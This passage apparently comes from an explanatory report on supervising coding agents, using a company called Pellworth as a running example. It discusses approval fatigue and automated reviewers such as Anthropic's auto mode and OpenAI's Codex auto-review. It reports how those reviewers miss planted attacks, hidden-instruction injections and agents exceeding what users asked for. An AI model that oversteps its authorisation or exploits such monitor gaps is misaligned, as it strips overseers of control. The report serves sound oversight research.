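Training can also help if people experience the machine failing. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults when it stayed silent, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

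Pellworth could therefore run exercises in which a change contains a serious fault but the tests pass and the automated reviewer allows everything. That might teach Marit not to treat a lack of warnings as proof of safety. Teaching her to doubt fluent but mistaken explanations would probably require separate exercises that include them, and the study gives no evidence that those would work.

The last part of this response is regular manual work. If Marit fixed faults without the agent one day every two weeks, it would take a tenth of her time. The evidence that supervisors lose skill is uncertain, so the strongest reason to spend that time is that somebody at Pellworth has to be able to finish a database change that the agent left half done.

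### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues think piecemeal fixes miss the main problem, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs attention, knowledge of the current situation and skill in the underlying task. In their account, long use of agents weakens all three, and developers make this worse by designing products around the agent's output and speed instead of the supervisor's needs. The supervisor is often also the user, who wants the job finished and so has a reason to click "yes".

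Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate models. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may favour such summaries, which then make careful review harder. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. It is plausible wherever approval counts as success, and a developer could test for it by checking whether people approve planted errors more often when newer models present them.

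Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction: people record their own view first, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Decision design: the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents it as a whole.
- Monitoring: the company tracks review times and plants errors.
- Training: people practise the task without AI and learn which errors to expect.
- Scheduling: supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
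- Role design: the person who approves the work doesn't gain from approving it, and has no output target that discourages scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these, partly because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a supervisor's judgement is failing. They acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a manager could use the data to judge performance. A measure also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. If Marit's bonus depended on her catch rate, she might learn to spot the tests instead of real faults. Role design is hard for a small company, which may have only one engineer who understands the reminder system.

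One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no display can prevent fatigue from a long day of approvals.

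The claim that supervision erodes skill is the least certain part of the argument, but most of the remedies don't depend on it. The evidence that attention declines is enough to justify breaks, fewer decisions and planted errors.

### Automated review

In Anthropic's auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. A separate model checks riskier actions, starting with a quick check that leans towards blocking. If this flags an action, the model runs a slower check that uses reasoning, and often classifies the action as harmless.

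The reviewing model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't persuade the model to make a bad decision. Marit doesn't have this protection, because she usually reads the agent's explanation first.

In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

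#### Evidence from real use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

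The advantage could depend on how often the safety system flagged each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and the advantage would disappear. If the system flagged both kinds equally often and people used the two modes for similar work, the advantage would be real. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, so the comparison is encouraging but can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

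#### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode's reviewer, and the miss rate fell to 7%.

That 7% includes attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that it never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be:

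0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the figure doesn't predict how much auto mode would miss at Pellworth.

In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead agents with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helped, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without that protection.

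Results can be far worse on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that an early version let through 81% of unauthorised actions. They stress that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests involved very different tasks. A company that often gives vague instructions should still take the result seriously.

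Mistaken blocks are another drawback. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that people who face too many of them may turn the reviewer off or grant broader permissions. A rate of 0.4% would mean about 16 mistaken blocks a day at Pellworth. That is probably tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the job, but much less so if each block stops a night's work.

### Authority that can lapse

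Agents can keep permissions after the reason for granting them is gone, and better prompts or reviewers don't fix this. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting it changes. A person sets the maximum authority, and within that limit the system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. For example, a genuine test report may no longer apply after the supplier replaces the model.

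Shajari's example is an agent that trades shares. If a market crash creates conditions the agent wasn't tested in, the system can lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If an order was approved under version 41 and the agent's authority has since shrunk under version 42, the program that sends orders rejects the order. The agent can regain authority when the evidence improves, but only up to the ceiling.

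Pellworth could have used this idea in March by making the agent's database password valid only while Marit read each command. The password would then have expired when she stopped reading them.

A condition needs a threshold, but a good reviewer can fall below it by chance. Suppose the agent may submit changes on Marit's approval alone only while she catches at least 70% of planted errors, and otherwise needs a second engineer's approval too. With 20 planted errors a month, the agent would have needed the second approval from May, when Marit caught 13. But a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would catch fewer than 14 in about 9% of months, and would have about a two in three chance of failing at least once in a year. Applying the threshold to each quarter's 60 errors instead would cut that chance to under 10%. Marit caught 40 of 60 from April to June, so the agent would still have needed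 the second approval half a year before December.

The evidence for conditional authority is thin. Shajari tested it in one simulated trading system, where it reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. That shows the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm in a real company. The mechanism also depends on somebody noticing the relevant change, so a fall in Marit's catch rate can't trigger a reduction in authority if Pellworth never measures it.

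Related proposals focus on how agents gain authority. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an agent that gives advice to one that works largely alone within set policies. An agent advances as it proves reliable. The paper illustrates the stages with an email agent but doesn't test them. Pellworth needs a way to move its agent back to earlier stages at least as much as a way to advance it, because the agent gained authority without first proving reliable.

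### Limiting what the agent can reach

Supervisors will miss some errors under any of these arrangements, so a company can also reduce the damage they do. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. At Pellworth, the agent could work overnight on a copy of the database containing invented patients, and the March password could have expired once someone had fixed the urgent fault.

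Suppose 36 of the agent's 40 irreversible actions a day affect the live database. If the agent did that work on a copy, four irreversible actions a day would remain, and Marit could spend ten minutes on each. The agent could still write a faulty change that somebody later installs, so her review of finished work would matter as much as before.

Because ExxonMobil's oilfield system can only give advice, Zheng and colleagues explain, its failures appear as bad recommendations, which an engineer can still reject.

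OpenAI also starts with technical boundaries for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how a second agent can give that approval. In their example of use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The second agent approves 713 of the other 720, and only three end with a question to a person. The second agent blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that its review does not guarantee security.

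A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sealed environment, records what it changes and gives a model a short report to review. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. Across 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with 19.7% when every command went ahead and at least 14.8% with each of six other systems.

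They also tested pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where only one of each pair did damage. Without the report of effects, the reviewing model blocked 62% of the harmless versions. With it, the model blocked 1% of them and still stopped 84% of the harmful commands. The report helped the reviewer tell the two apart, whereas a stricter reviewer would have blocked more of both. The system can't recall an email that has left the sandbox, so it has to cut off outside connections during the trial run.

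Limits usually take work to maintain, since someone has to set up access for each new job. Frustrated users may remove limits altogether if they block ordinary work, especially when a deadline is urgent. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

### Better control or a transfer of authority?

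In Anthropic's August experiment, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which supports the view that automated review improves control. But Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

Critics can reply that automated review completes the transfer of authority that approval fatigue began, because the person stops deciding, gets less practice and has even less reason to look at what the agent does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but for properties that need no judgement. Auto mode goes further by judging whether a user has consented. Trębacz and colleagues hope that people will eventually trust agents with the same permissions as employees, though they say agents aren't ready yet. For anyone who opposes that goal, automated review is a step in the wrong direction even if it catches more errors.

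OpenAI says its automated review changes only how the system handles approval requests, not which files or networks an agent can reach. That limit is important, but the agent still does more without a person deciding, so its exercised authority grows. Whether the company keeps control depends on who sets the reviewer's rules, who checks for what it misses and who can reverse the move to automated review.

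Anthropic writes the fixed part of auto mode's rules. Customers can specify which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow, and can add prohibitions that no user's request overrides. OpenAI's *Auto-review* links to the exact policy its reviewer follows, so customers can inspect it. Pellworth kept the default rules, which can't account for its billing team still using the old reminders table. If Pellworth added a rule to protect that table, it would be deciding for itself that the table needs protection, and the model would only have to apply the rule.

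A log of blocked actions doesn't include the harmful actions that the automated reviewer allowed. To find out what the reviewer misses, Pellworth would have to plant harmful commands for it, as it does for Marit, and have an engineer check a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. Someone independent of the supplier should choose the tests, since outsiders can find failures that the supplier can then correct, as Apollo did for Anthropic.

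An administrator can reverse the change by choosing another default or turning auto mode off. But if Pellworth did so in December, Marit would have to review 4,000 actions a day, which would take 11 hours at ten seconds each. She could take the decisions back only if the agent did less work or asked only about the actions that matter most. Pellworth could test whether that is feasible by switching the automated reviewer off for a day every few months, with the agent confined to a copy of the system.
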